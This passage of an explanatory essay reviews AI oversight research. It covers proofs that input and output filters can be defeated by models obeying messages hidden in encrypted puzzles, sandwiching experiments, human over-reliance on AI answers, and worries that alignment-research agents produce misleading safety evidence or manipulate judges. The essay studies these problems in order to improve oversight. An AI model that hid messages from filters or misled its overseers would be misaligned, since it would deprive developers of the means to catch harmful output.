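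In two further versions of the proof, the model helps the attacker more directly. Either they share a secret key, or the attacker uses the model's public key. A filter then fails even if it has more computing power than the model, as long as it can't break the encryption.

The result for output filters requires a standard of harm that neither the model nor the filter can access while the system is running. Ball and colleagues construct a model and a standard of harm for which no efficient filter can tell harmful outputs from safe ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. Whether an output is harmful depends on a message hidden in it by a similar method. Ball and colleagues note that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. They are concerned with outputs such as a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain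 clients.

These proofs show that such models can exist, but they don't give a failure rate for the filters on today's chatbots. The target model in the main proof looks for hidden puzzles and obeys what it finds. Ball and colleagues concede that this behaviour may be contrived, and ordinary chatbots have no such mechanism. An output filter could still catch an obviously harmful answer from an ordinary chatbot, however well the attacker had disguised the request. The proofs also don't apply directly to filters that read a model's activations, such as the probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, though a probe might still fail to stop the attack.

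Ball and colleagues conclude more broadly that safety cannot come from external filters alone. They defend their use of artificial examples by citing a flaw in Ethereum blockchain programs that once seemed purely theoretical, but that an attacker used in 2016 to steal more than $60 million. This precedent is a reason to take the proof seriously for models that might be hiding something from their developers, but it doesn't show that such models are common. A filter that works well on a cooperative chatbot is still a useful baseline for that kind of system.

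### When the judge knows less than the model

In her 2021 essay, Cotra also suggested a way to test oversight before models surpass every human expert. In this approach, which she called sandwiching, researchers choose a task at which a model is better than one group of people but worse than another. The less capable group then tries to get good work from the model without the experts' help. In one of her examples, people who speak only English would use a French dictionary to train a model to translate as well as if bilingual people had trained it.

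*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a simplified version run at Anthropic, in which people answered difficult multiple-choice questions and could consult an unreliable AI assistant. Some questions came from MMLU, and others were about a story of roughly 5,000 words that participants had five minutes to study. The researchers meant chatting with the assistant to be a trivial baseline for more complex methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides between them.

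People with the assistant scored about 10 points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they did without help. But the participants could only talk to the model, not retrain it, and the researchers used existing answer keys instead of experts. Only five people worked on each set of 100 questions, and the researchers excluded one from each group for doing too well without help. The exclusions make sense because the test is about people who know less than the model, but they left only four people per task.

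*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the data and found a less encouraging explanation for part of the gain. On MMLU, people were less likely to be right when they exchanged more than one message with the assistant. They may just have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

This strategy can beat the model without anyone detecting a single mistake in its reasoning. If people know the answers to a share k of the questions, and the model is right on a share m of all questions regardless of what people know, then:

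gain over the model alone = k × (1 − m)

If k is 20% and m is 75%, the gain is five points. If a better model gets 95% right, the gain shrinks to one point. A baseline that depends on people's own knowledge therefore becomes less useful as models improve.

To reduce this effect, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each person answered four two-option questions, and the model was right on exactly three. Half the participants read the model's arguments for both options before talking to it.

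| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People before consulting the model | 55% |
| People after consulting the model | 69% |
| People after reading arguments for both options and consulting the model | 73% |
| Model alone | 75% |

Accepting the model's answer would have worked better on average than questioning it. People were right in 72 of the 192 cases where the model was wrong, but the overall results imply that they also rejected about 100 of its correct answers. The arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall. They did help when the model was wrong, although this finding came from an exploratory analysis. In a second study, people checked a model's answers through online research and became more confident in them, even when those answers were wrong.

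An oversight method therefore has to beat the model alone as well as the unaided person. Another simple baseline is to divide the work between them, much as Na suggested passing a classifier's uncertain cases to a person. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes ten experiments in which people rated the accuracy of statements, with some form of AI assistance in nine of the experiments. The model's ratings were better than those of any group of people when it was very confident, but people were more accurate when it was less confident. This division works as long as the model's confidence is a good guide to its mistakes, but it doesn't protect against a model that is confidently wrong.

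Later researchers have extended sandwiching to open-ended work. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), a person who may lack expertise in software development guides a model in writing a document. An expert judges only the finished document, based on how well it matches what that person wanted.

For some tasks, no single expert can judge the whole answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) shows how to estimate a system's performance from complementary labels, which identify a wrong answer without giving the right one. Suppose each question has four options and an expert rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. If the model chooses the excluded option 10% of the time, it must be wrong about three times as often, so its accuracy is about 70%. In this example, researchers would need about four times as many questions to match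 the precision of a full answer key.

Cotra hoped that techniques that let less capable people match experts in sandwiching experiments would also work for AI that surpasses everyone. Yudkowsky warned that this requires several conditions to remain true. For instance, the model in the experiment may be too weak to understand and manipulate its judges, or researchers may have optimized it far less for high scores than they would later. A more powerful model may also face a different environment once it can change the world around it. A sandwiching experiment can show that a method fails, but a success doesn't show that these conditions will still hold for more capable systems.

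### When AI does the alignment research

Checking is even harder when the output is alignment research. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that AI agents could produce convincing but badly mistaken evidence that a new model is safe, even if they aren't trying to deceive anyone. The paper, from the UK AI Security Institute, does not estimate how often this would happen.

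When Chen and colleagues' agents tried to raise a safety score, the researchers could check whether it had risen. But deciding what the score implies about a more capable model takes judgement, and Bowkis and colleagues think people make systematic errors in such judgements. Agents trained to win human approval would tend to keep making the mistakes that people overlook. They might also make mistakes unlike any that human researchers make, which reviewers wouldn't know to look for.

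Combining many studies doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose ten papers conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten were wrong would be about one in ten million. But if the only possible source of error were an assumption they all shared, that chance would be 20%. Papers by copies of one AI model are especially likely to share assumptions.

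In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this may not happen in alignment research, because developers could release a dangerous model before anyone finds the error. For now, researchers can reliably test their techniques only on models weaker than people.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest practising on research questions that experts can judge but non-experts cannot, as in sandwiching. Agents could also try to reproduce research whose results people already know but which is too recent to be in the agents' training data. In another proposed test, one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team tries to find them with AI assistance. The simple baseline for that test would be reviewers with the same papers and the same amount of time but no AI assistance.
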